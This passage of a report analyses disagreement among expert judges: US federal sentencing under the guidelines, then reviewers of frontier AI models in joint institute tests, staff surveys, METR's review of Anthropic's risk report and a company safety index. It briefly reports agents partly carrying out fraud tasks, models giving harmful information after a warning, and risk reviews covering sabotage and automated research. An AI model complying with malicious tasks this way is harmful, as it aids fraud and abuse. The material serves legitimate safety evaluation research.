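The rules that Judge Frankel had called for became the federal sentencing guidelines, which bound American judges from November 1987 until January 2005. The courts kept records throughout, so researchers can compare judges' sentences before the guidelines, under them and after they became optional.

### How the sentencing guidelines worked

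Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write federal sentencing guidelines. A judge started with a base score for the crime, adjusted it for details such as the quantity of drugs, and then scored the offender's criminal record. The two scores led to one of 258 boxes in a grid (Anderson, Kling and Stith, *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, 1999). Each box gave a sentencing range in months, with the top at most about 25 percent above the bottom.

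If the range ran from 40 to 50 months, sentences at opposite ends would have a relative difference of 22 percent. In the 1974 experiment, when judges had no such limits, the median difference in the bank robber's sentence was 40 percent.

Judges could leave the range for two reasons. They could give a lower sentence if the offender had helped to prosecute someone else and the prosecutor asked for it, which happened in nearly 20 percent of cases by the mid-1990s. They could also go above or below the range if they explained what made the case unusual, which they did in another 10 to 12 percent. The same law abolished parole, so a board could no longer release prisoners early.

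In principle, the grid could reduce all three components of noise. A generally harsh judge had little room to add years, which limited level noise. A judge who considered robbery far worse than fraud had to use the Commission's scores for both, which limited pattern noise. A judge's bad mood could change a sentence only within the range, which limited occasion noise.

### Judges before and after 1987

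Anderson and colleagues compared the average sentences of judges in the same courthouse, where a lottery should give each judge a similar caseload. They interviewed court clerks about how the lottery worked and dropped offices where the mix of crimes differed too much from judge to judge. This left 77,201 cases in 26 offices between 1981 and 1993.

| | 1986–87 | 1988–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence, counting no prison as zero | 29 months | 35 months |
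| Expected gap between two judges' averages | 17% | 11% |
| The same gap in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The gap fell by about a third as a percentage but by only a fifth in months, because sentences became longer. These figures measure only level noise.

Stith was already a critic of the guidelines, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate their success. But the fall of six percentage points has a standard error of about two points, and its size depends on which years and judges are compared. When Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the gap fell only from 17 to 13 percent, which could be due to chance.

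It is also uncertain how much of the agreement was due to the guidelines. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not come under them, which would hide some of their effect. But Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially to the agreement.

Level noise was smaller in these real sentences than in the constructed cases, even before the guidelines. A gap of 17 percent implies a standard deviation of about 15 percent of the average sentence. In the survey of 208 judges, level noise was 2.5 years, or 36 percent of the seven-year average. The comparison is rough, because the survey included judges from the whole country and only two types of crime.

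*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) compared sentences from 1984–85 with those from 1994–95, when the guidelines were well established. It estimated how much of the variance in sentences came from judges' general severity (level noise) and how much from judges being harsher on some types of crime than on others (one form of pattern noise).

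| | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Same 42 judges in nine cities: general severity | 2.3% (7.9 months) | 1.2% (7.6 months) |
| Same 42 judges in nine cities: severity by type of crime | 5.2% (11.7 months) | 6.9% (18.0 months) |
| All judges in 41 cities: general severity | 2.4% (8.9 months) | 1.6% (9.7 months) |
| All judges in 41 cities: severity by type of crime | 6.0% (14.1 months) | 4.8% (16.6 months) |

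The months in brackets are standard deviations. Hofer and colleagues emphasise the percentages and call the guidelines a modest success, because the share of variance due to judges' general severity fell by nearly half among the same judges and by a third in the larger sample. But in months, level noise barely changed in one sample and rose in the other. Sentences had become longer and more varied overall, so the share of variance due to differences between judges could fall without judges agreeing more closely.

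Anderson and colleagues' figures are better evidence on level noise because their model accounts for the differences that chance alone would produce between identical judges. Shares of variance, like reliability, depend on how much the cases differ.

There is little sign that the guidelines reduced pattern noise. Disagreement by type of crime was larger than level noise in both periods, and its share rose in one sample and fell in the other. Chance inflates these figures too, since some judges had few cases of a given type. Hofer and colleagues analysed each type of crime separately and found that the share of variance due to judges fell from 7.5 to 4.6 percent for drug cases but rose from 15.8 to 18.9 percent for robbery and from 5.9 to 10.4 percent for immigration offences.

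The Sentencing Commission found far larger effects in its own 1991 evaluation. It matched offenders by crime, criminal record and other facts, then measured the range of the middle 80 percent of their sentences. That range shrank from 138 months to 26 for unarmed bank robbers with previous convictions, and from 78 months to 28 for heroin dealers with no record.

These ranges include pattern and occasion noise, which a comparison of averages does not, and this is one reason the effect is larger. But the Commission matched offenders on the facts that the guidelines count, so the narrower range partly reflects judges following the guidelines. Judges in the 1980s also set longer sentences because they expected parole boards to shorten them, and longer sentences tend to vary by more months.

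Parole boards, which had their own guidelines, had already evened out some of the differences. The Commission found that variation in the time offenders could expect to spend in prison fell in all eight matched groups, but the fall was statistically significant in only three. The sentencing guidelines therefore seem to have made the sentences judges announced more consistent, but to have had a smaller and less certain effect on how long similar offenders spent in prison.

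### Discretion moved to prosecutors and police

A judge with less freedom cannot correct an unusually harsh or lenient decision made earlier in the case. Under the guidelines, a prosecutor who charged a crime with a ten-year minimum largely settled the sentence, though another prosecutor might have chosen a charge that led to five years for the same person. An undercover agent partly determined a seller's punishment by choosing how much of a drug to buy. Probation officers gained influence because they advised judges on the facts used to calculate the scores.

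Prosecutors' policies varied widely. In 1994, judges in Connecticut reduced the defendant's sentence for helping the prosecution in 8.5 percent of cases, while judges in eastern Pennsylvania did so in 49.3 percent. Judges could not give this reduction unless the prosecutor requested it, so much of the difference probably came from prosecutors, although the two districts also had different cases.

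Comparing judges' averages cannot detect this kind of noise. If a lottery sends every judge a similar mix of cases from harsh and lenient prosecutors, the judges' averages will be similar even when a defendant's sentence depends heavily on who brought the charges. Anderson and colleagues warn that the guidelines may have increased disagreement in decisions made before sentencing, but they did not measure it. Researchers who traced cases from arrest to sentence found that these earlier decisions can substantially affect racial disparity, according to the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013). That finding does not show how much individual prosecutors disagree.

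Differences between cities also grew. In Hofer and colleagues' larger sample, the city accounted for 1.8 percent of the variance in sentences before the guidelines and 5.6 percent under them. Most of the increase seems to have come from drug cases. Cases are not randomly assigned to cities, so the kinds of drug crime prosecuted may have come to differ more from city to city.

### What happened when the guidelines became advisory

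In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. Judges still had to consult the guidelines but no longer had to follow them. In December 2007 *Gall* made it harder for appeal courts to overturn sentences outside the guideline range, and *Kimbrough* let judges depart from the range because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy.

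Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings. The expected gap between two random judges therefore rose from about 2.9 to 6.0 months. Anderson and colleagues had estimated a gap of 4.9 months for 1986–87. The samples and methods differ, but on these figures the guidelines reduced level noise only while they were binding.

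Some judges changed much more than others. Yang describes a study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston. Some continued to sentence below the guideline range in about 16 percent of cases, while others raised their rate to as much as 53 percent. In the published version of her paper, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang adds that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system. If habit kept the older judges' sentences similar, disagreement should have continued to grow as they retired.

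In *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), the U.S. Sentencing Commission found growing differences between judges in the same city, across 30 cities. It calculated the average percentage by which each judge's sentences were above or below the minimum of the guideline range, then compared judges within each city.

| Period | Average gap between the highest and lowest judge | Average standard deviation |
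|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to December 2007 | 18.2 points | 5.8 points |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 23.7 points | 7.7 points |
| October 2011 to September 2017 | 27.6 points | 8.3 points |

For a crime with a guideline minimum of 60 months, these standard deviations imply that the expected gap between two judges grew from about 3.9 to 5.6 months. Most of the increase came immediately after the 2007 rulings. The first period falls after *Booker*, so the table doesn't show any change that *Booker* itself caused. It also takes the guideline minimum as given, so it leaves out disagreement about the facts that determine that minimum.

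The gap between the extremes exaggerates the later growth, because the last period is twice as long as the first and more judges probably served in it. The standard deviation is a better guide, and it rose in 23 of the 27 cities with enough judges to calculate it. Districts also moved further apart after *Booker* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2020).

TRAC, whose asylum records appear earlier, also publishes federal sentences by judge. Its *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* covers fiscal years 2007 to 2011 and finds statistically significant differences between judges' median sentences in 62 percent of 154 courthouses. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 2016 to 2020 and finds a gap of at least 16 months between the highest and lowest median sentences in half of 159 courthouses. The gap was 64 months among 23 judges in Philadelphia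 and 16 months among 12 judges in Miami.

These records begin too late to show what the guidelines achieved, but large differences remain while judges still consult the grid. Where judges do agree, the reason may sometimes have little to do with them. In TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing*, both judges in Rhode Island had a median drug sentence of exactly 60 months, and four judges in central Illinois had medians of about 120 months. Five and ten years are the usual mandatory minimums for drug trafficking, so Congress and the prosecutors may have chosen those sentences.

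Evidence in Yang's published version suggests that prosecutors apply mandatory minimums selectively, according to which judge will pass sentence. This could widen the gap between judges' sentences or conceal part of it, depending on which judges they target. Yang argues that taking discretion away from judges again would not address prosecutors' contribution to the gap.

### Averaging independent judgments

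An organisation can also leave every assessor's freedom intact and average several judgments of the same case. If n assessors judge independently, their noise partly cancels:

noise of the average = noise of one assessor / √n

Averaging reduces level, pattern and occasion noise together, because each judge on a panel brings a different level, pattern and mood. In the survey of 208 judges, one judge's sentence had system noise of 4.3 years. The average of three independent judges' sentences would have noise of 2.5 years, and the average of nine, 1.4 years. Halving the noise requires four times as many people.

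The formula fails if assessors make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two assessors' errors on a case, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. A share r of each assessor's error variance is then common to the whole panel and survives averaging, while the rest shrinks in proportion to the panel's size:

error variance of the average = error variance of one assessor × (r + (1 − r) / n)

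Suppose one assessor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point risk scale, and the assessors have no overall bias.

| Assessors on the panel | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 7.3 points |
| 9 | 3.3 points | 6.1 points |

If assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, even an infinitely large panel would have errors of 5.5 points, making it about as accurate as three or four independent assessors. Fingerprint examiners' errors are also correlated. Two examiners wrongly exclude the same matching pair about three times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

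Whether a noise audit can reveal the correlation depends on its source. If the whole profession has learned the same faulty rule, every panel will make the same mistake. Two panels of nine will then agree closely, with noise of only 2.8 points in the example, although their errors are more than twice as large. But if panel members influence one another during discussion, each panel may settle on a different mistake. The panels will then disagree by as much as the right-hand column implies, even though the members of each panel seem to agree.

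Many hospitals hold tumour boards, meetings where specialists discuss a patient's treatment. Wahid and colleagues point out that discussion can spread one person's error to the others, and suggest that members write down their recommendations beforehand. This takes clinicians some time, but without it a board of nine may add little to the judgement of the first person to speak.

Past consultations with colleagues also did not seem to make the sentences of judges in the Eastern District of New York more consistent with those of other judges when they sentenced alone in the 1974 experiment. This result does not show whether the consultations narrowed differences in the cases the judges discussed.

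### Reference cases and written standards

A shared rating scale defines what each score means for all assessors, often through worked reference cases, such as one plant rated 40 and another rated 70. It most directly reduces level noise, because someone who scores every reference case ten points too high can see the error and adjust.

If all 208 judges in the survey corrected perfectly for their own general severity, system noise would fall from 4.3 years to the residual of 3.5 years.

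A few reference cases are not enough for that correction. A judge's sentence in one reference case reflects his reaction to that particular offender as well as his general severity, and a correction from it would carry that reaction into every other case. With k reference cases, and unrelated reactions to different cases, the remaining noise variance is:

remaining noise² = residual² × (1 + 1 / k)

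One reference case would increase the judges' noise from 4.3 to 4.9 years. Two would leave it almost unchanged, and ten would reduce it to 3.6 years. Reference cases therefore help most when assessors differ mainly in overall severity.

They can also reduce pattern noise if they cover the distinctions that assessors weigh differently. The judges' largest such disagreement was over robbery and fraud. Removing both this disagreement and their differences in general severity would reduce system noise to about 2.9 years. The calculation assumes that judges accept the common scale, but many did not once the sentencing guidelines became advisory.

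Written standards can settle more specific disagreements. The ammonia plant teams removed nearly half their noise variance by agreeing on basic facts such as how much of each pipe to count. Most of that reduction was probably in pattern noise, since each assumption affected only some accidents.

Cancer doctors face a similar problem when they outline a tumour on a scan to show where radiation should go. Their guidelines define which tissue to include and often provide an atlas of example outlines. The definitions should reduce pattern noise over particular tissues, and the atlas should also reduce level noise between doctors who draw large outlines and those who draw small ones. Wahid and colleagues write that guidelines and checklists have made treatment more consistent and improved patients' outcomes. They give no measurements of disagreement before and after, so their article is weak evidence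 of the size of the improvement. They also caution that following guidelines strictly can prevent a doctor from adapting treatment to an unusual patient.

### Training that faded

In July 2006 TRAC published its first study of the wide differences between immigration judges' asylum decisions. The following month the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, ordered a review and announced broader reforms. The immigration courts confirmed the differences and responded with more training, mentoring and supervision. These measures left each judge free to decide but might bring the judges' standards closer together.

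TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) reports that differences between judges had decreased "somewhat" by 2009 but had increased again by 2016 in 12 of the 16 courts that TRAC compared. A year later, most courts had changed little, and the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was about 88 percentage points in both San Francisco and Newark.

TRAC notes that the courts' backlog had grown and that officials had shifted their attention to speed. Both are plausible reasons for the relapse, but judges also joined and left, and no comparable group of courts went without the training. For the same reasons, the early improvement could have had causes other than the training.

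The records also do not always make clear which judge decided a case. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reports that different judges presided over the first and last hearings in 28.7 percent of cases, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome to the judge first assigned to the case. At most, TRAC's figures show that training and supervision reduced level noise for a few years.

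## What is known about different reviewers of the same AI model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full noise audit of the people who judge how dangerous an AI model is. The available evidence comes from government institutes that tested models together, surveys of one developer's staff, outside reviews of that developer's reports, and a panel that grades AI companies.

### Who reviews a frontier model

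A developer's own staff are usually the first to review a frontier AI model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model. The card reports tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and can exceed 200 pages. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low". Two reviewers who both call a risk "low" may have in mind probabilities that differ tenfold, so verdicts in words can hide disagreement.

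Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. A system card mainly describes what one model can do, while a risk report also includes an argument about how likely a catastrophe is.

Both documents refer to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards under a developer's policy. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic would need to tighten security and explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Reviewers have to decide whether or not a model has reached the threshold, although abilities improve gradually and Anthropic sees no "bright line" where they become concerning. Two reviewers who differ only slightly about a model near the threshold can therefore reach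 opposite conclusions.

Government institutes test some models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both tested Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says the US center assessed its hacking abilities over one week. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complains that outside testers now get only days. METR, a nonprofit, also tests models and reviews developers' arguments about risk, sometimes with access to unpublished material. Rating panels work mostly from public documents and questionnaires.

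Reviewers can disagree because their tests gave different results, or because they interpret the same results differently. The joint tests by government institutes are mainly evidence about differences in results, while the staff surveys and outside reviews are mainly evidence about differences in interpretation.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, now long out of date. They describe the exercise in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The tests were public and probably too easy for the model even then, but the institutes wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about Llama.

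| Institute | School mathematics, correct answers | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 |

For the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. But Singapore's first result marked 10.1 percent of the model's answers wrong, almost three times the American figure of 3.6 percent. The institutes exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they allowed the model for its reasoning. Once they had aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent correct. The engineers at the ammonia plant had a similar problem when they counted different lengths of the same pipe.

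The gap in reading comprehension was deliberate. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. The margins of error stated for the two scores were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, because they covered chance variation but not the effect of each team's choices. Someone who read only one result would have thought it far more precise than it was.

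If a threshold concerns the most that a skilled user could get out of a model, weak instructions make the model look less capable than it is, and careful ones give a more accurate score. Averaging the three scores would therefore not give the best estimate. Disagreement of this kind is partly noise and partly a bias towards underestimating the model.

Three expert teams differed by 6.5 points on school mathematics because of details of their software, so reviewers of more complicated tests should expect such details to matter too. But the size of these gaps is weak evidence of how large they would be in tests of dangerous abilities, which are harder to run and score.

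### Human and AI graders

The institutes ran two larger exercises in 2025. Singapore ran the main tests for all the institutes this time, and each institute had people grade the results in its own languages. AI models graded the same results, so the institutes could measure how often human and AI graders disagreed.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which answered questions in ten languages about topics such as crime and privacy. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud, and others were harmless requests with a hidden trap.

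| What the graders judged | AI grader | Disagreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | One model | Up to 18.9% (Japanese) |
| Agents' actions | Larger model | 15% to 36%, depending on language |
| Agents' actions | Smaller model | 23% to 41%, depending on language |

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average rates of disagreement with humans of about 23 and 28 percent for the agents. Humans passed only about 35 percent of the agents' attempts, so a grader that failed every attempt without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35 percent of the time. The smaller model did only modestly better than that.

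AI graders were usually more lenient than people. Many answers began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the AI grader often accepted them because of the warning. When an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. In both examples, graders saw the same behaviour but disagreed about how much compliance should count as a failure. However, both AI graders were stricter than people on the agents' tasks in Mandarin.

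Some of the disagreements were over questions that people might also disagree about. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model listed practical requirements and recommended consulting a lawyer or a testing service. The AI grader accepted the answer as factual, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the test.

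Neither exercise was designed to measure how often two people disagree. The published rates treat the human verdict as correct, but human verdicts also varied. Vij and colleagues note that annotators occasionally changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again, which is occasion noise. Seah and colleagues describe cases where one annotator saw harm and another did not. They also noticed that some annotators insisted on a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. Fingerprint examiners likewise differ in how readily they call a comparison inconclusive.

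The closest estimate of human noise comes from comparisons between languages. Vij and colleagues looked at cases where answers to the same prompt in English and another language got different verdicts. They attribute over 80 percent of these mismatches to real differences in content, so up to a fifth could be due to the graders. This estimate is weak because most languages had few graders and little cross-checking.

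Graders can also disagree because they apply different laws. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired. A prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe that copyright therefore no longer tested for misuse. A grader applying the law of a country where the copyright still held could have reached the opposite verdict without either grader being wrong.

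### How much the test settings mattered

In the other half of the 2025 agent exercise, UK AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on hacking challenges. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) dates the results to July 2025. The institutes first agreed on common settings, then changed one at a time. Neither changing the instructions nor removing single tools had a significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes.

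The exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it reduced one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but UK AISI's summary of the same exercise mistakenly names Model F.

These results suggest that once institutes share a basic method, small choices matter less than the 2024 pilot implied. The evidence is limited, because the institutes tried only a few variations and both models failed most challenges in the harder set whatever the settings. A more capable model might have benefited more from extra text or better instructions.

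Repeated attempts mattered more. Each agent tried every challenge ten times. On the easier set of 79 challenges, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 challenges, and the other model did so for 45. Two reviewers who each ran one attempt would often have recorded different results for the same challenge, even with identical settings. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so reviewers can reduce this source of disagreement with a few more attempts.

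The institutes' network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI (2026) lists the United States among its ten members. The network has begun to publish common guidance, including *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Shared methods should bring test results closer together, but reviewers still have to decide what the results mean.

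### Asking a developer's own staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher. These surveys come closer than any other published evidence to having several people judge the same model against the same threshold.

| Model | People surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Estimated gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 7 | None said yes | 15% to 100% |
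| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 18 | None said yes, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 16 | Five did not at first call it unlikely within three months | Not given here |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 18 | One said yes, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months | Typically about fourfold output |

For the two 2025 models, each participant spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, so they judged the same model on different evidence. A model may help one researcher's work much more than another's, so some of the spread in their answers comes from real differences between their jobs.

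The seven participants in the Sonnet 4.5 survey disagreed strongly, mildly or not at all, depending on the measure. Anthropic published six individual estimates of how much the model increased productivity: 15, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 100 percent. (The seventh participant gave only comments.) The median relative difference between two of these estimates is 67 percent, larger than the difference among the insurer's underwriters. If the same answers are expressed as total output, from 1.15 to 2 times the normal amount, the median difference is only 15 percent. All seven agreed that the model could not replace a junior researcher.

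The choice of average mattered for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had said it would rule out the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of productivity was below three times normal. Anthropic reports a median gain of 100 percent, or twice normal output, which met the second condition. The mean gain was 220 percent, or 3.2 times normal, which would not have met it. A few very high estimates raised the mean but had little effect on the median. Using the median makes sense if those participants were exaggerating, but not if they had found a better way to use the model.

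Anthropic recruited most of the 18 participants from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, Claude Code, so they were not a random sample. They knew the product well but may also have been unusually enthusiastic about it. The participants, their number and the questions changed between models, so the surveys cannot show whether the staff were becoming more divided.

Participants' answers were no longer unanimous in Anthropic's April 2026 survey about Mythos Preview. One of the 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, but this time it did not have that discussion. It concluded that the survey was consistent with the model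 not being a replacement.

Mowshowitz argues that the answers were obviously consistent with the model falling short, and that the question should have been whether they were inconsistent with it being good enough. His objection is sound. A few people among 18 could say "yes" or "perhaps" whether or not the model was good enough, so their answers are weak evidence for either conclusion.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, rather than on the survey. The officer drew on conversations with staff and observations of their work. The company described the decision as informed but its basis as hard to spell out, and it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model. A single judgment cannot show how likely other people with the same access would have been to agree.

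The typical estimate of fourfold output would also have failed the threefold test of 2025. Anthropic argued that faster individual work does not speed up research in proportion, because progress also depends on computing power. It estimated that the model made overall progress less than twice as fast. Two reviewers could accept every answer in the survey and still disagree about how much the individual gains speed up overall progress.

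### METR and Anthropic read the same survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to rule anything out, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed the report's claims one by one.

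| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

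METR agreed with the main conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence for it was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. Its own tests persuaded it, as did months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An audit that compared only the final verdicts would count METR and Anthropic as agreeing and miss their disagreement about how much the survey proved.

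METR's most serious objection to the survey was to its answer options. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 percent. That option is far too broad to support a claim of very low risk, and it would also hide most of the disagreement between respondents. METR recommended adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any figure.

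The way Anthropic collected the answers could also have lowered them. Staff could read in the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor, along with the small number of respondents. It was more worried that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their work, which it had found in its own experiments with software developers.

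Five of the 16 respondents did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) explains in the summary of its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other 15 had said the chance was below 50 percent, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as if it said the same.

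Following up with only one side can create agreement even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose two respondents misunderstand the question, and one answers too high and the other too low. Talking only to those who gave high answers will correct the first mistake but not the second. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The first answers are more useful for measuring disagreement, and their 11 to 5 split shows much more of it than the published result did.

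METR and Anthropic also disagreed on two points about what had to be shown, and more accurate survey answers would not settle either one. Anthropic treated full automation of research as the danger point. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously before then, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though it thought the assumption was probably right.

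METR wrote two versions of its review. One covered the risk report as it stood in April, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version no longer lists the missing answer as a problem. METR was judging a different text, so the change is not occasion noise.

METR and Anthropic did not work independently. METR started from Anthropic's argument and sent the company a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it published no such objection and made no redactions. METR wants to limit that right in future reviews. METR may have ended up closer to Anthropic's view than a reviewer who started from the raw evidence would have, much as a second fingerprint examiner may be influenced by knowing the first one's conclusion. The case shows that an outside reviewer and a developer can disagree sharply about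 the same survey, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

Reviewers can also differ over which dangers belong in a report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report left cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but rejects it in practice. He adds that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

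In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, one evaluator assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using a single evaluator makes the four companies easier to compare, because none of them can get a harsher reviewer than the others. But this cannot show whether another evaluator would have judged all four differently.

### A panel that grades companies

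The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more reviewers, but they grade companies rather than models. In the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They all worked from evidence that the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had collected up to June 3. Five of the companies had also answered its questionnaire.

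The reviewers used a common grading scale but could weight the 37 indicators as they liked. One reviewer might grade a company's risk assessment mainly on its tests for dangerous abilities, and another mainly on whether outsiders had checked them. This freedom lets experts use their judgment but also allows pattern noise. The institute acknowledges the tension between discretion and consistency.

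Not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is an F, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how far the reviewers disagreed. A company would average 2.0 and get the same published grade whether four reviewers all gave it a C or two gave it an A and two gave it an F.

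If the same people grade all nine companies in an area, a harsh reviewer hardly changes the ranking. Comparisons between areas are less reliable, because each area may have different reviewers. Existential safety, which concerns preparations for controlling extremely capable AI, had the lowest grades in the index. This may be because the companies are least prepared in that area or because its reviewers were stricter.

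Small differences in the overall scores mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. A grade one full letter higher from one reviewer in one area would have been enough for a C+, since it would have raised the overall score by at least 0.024 points even with all seven reviewers grading that area. The panel had also gained a member between editions. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

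For companies' safety frameworks, the institute took its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of the same frameworks, but the institute's panel did the scoring. Comparing the two sets of ratings would be a small duplicate assessment. It would probably understate how much individual reviewers disagree, because averaging the panel's grades has already removed some of the noise.

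## How much disagreement to expect over one frontier AI model

Disagreement in other professions helps to estimate how far qualified reviewers would disagree about one frontier model. The ranges below are this report's own estimates. They assume that reviewers are competent, work without knowing one another's conclusions, have the same access to the model and answer the same written question. The calculations also assume that noise follows a bell curve and is equally large for every model. The biggest assumption is that AI reviewers disagree about as much as people who do similar work in older fields. Only the joint tests and staff surveys provide direct evidence about that.

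### How AI review compares with other professions

Professionals should disagree less if they see the same evidence, use a settled scale, find out how their judgments turned out, have similar training and face a question that doesn't depend on values.

| Assessors | Shared evidence | Settled scale | Feedback on outcomes | Common training | Values in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint examiners | Same images | Fixed answers, no standard for "enough detail" | Mainly in tests | Largely | Few |
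| Underwriters | Same file | Dollars | Late and partial | Same company | Some |
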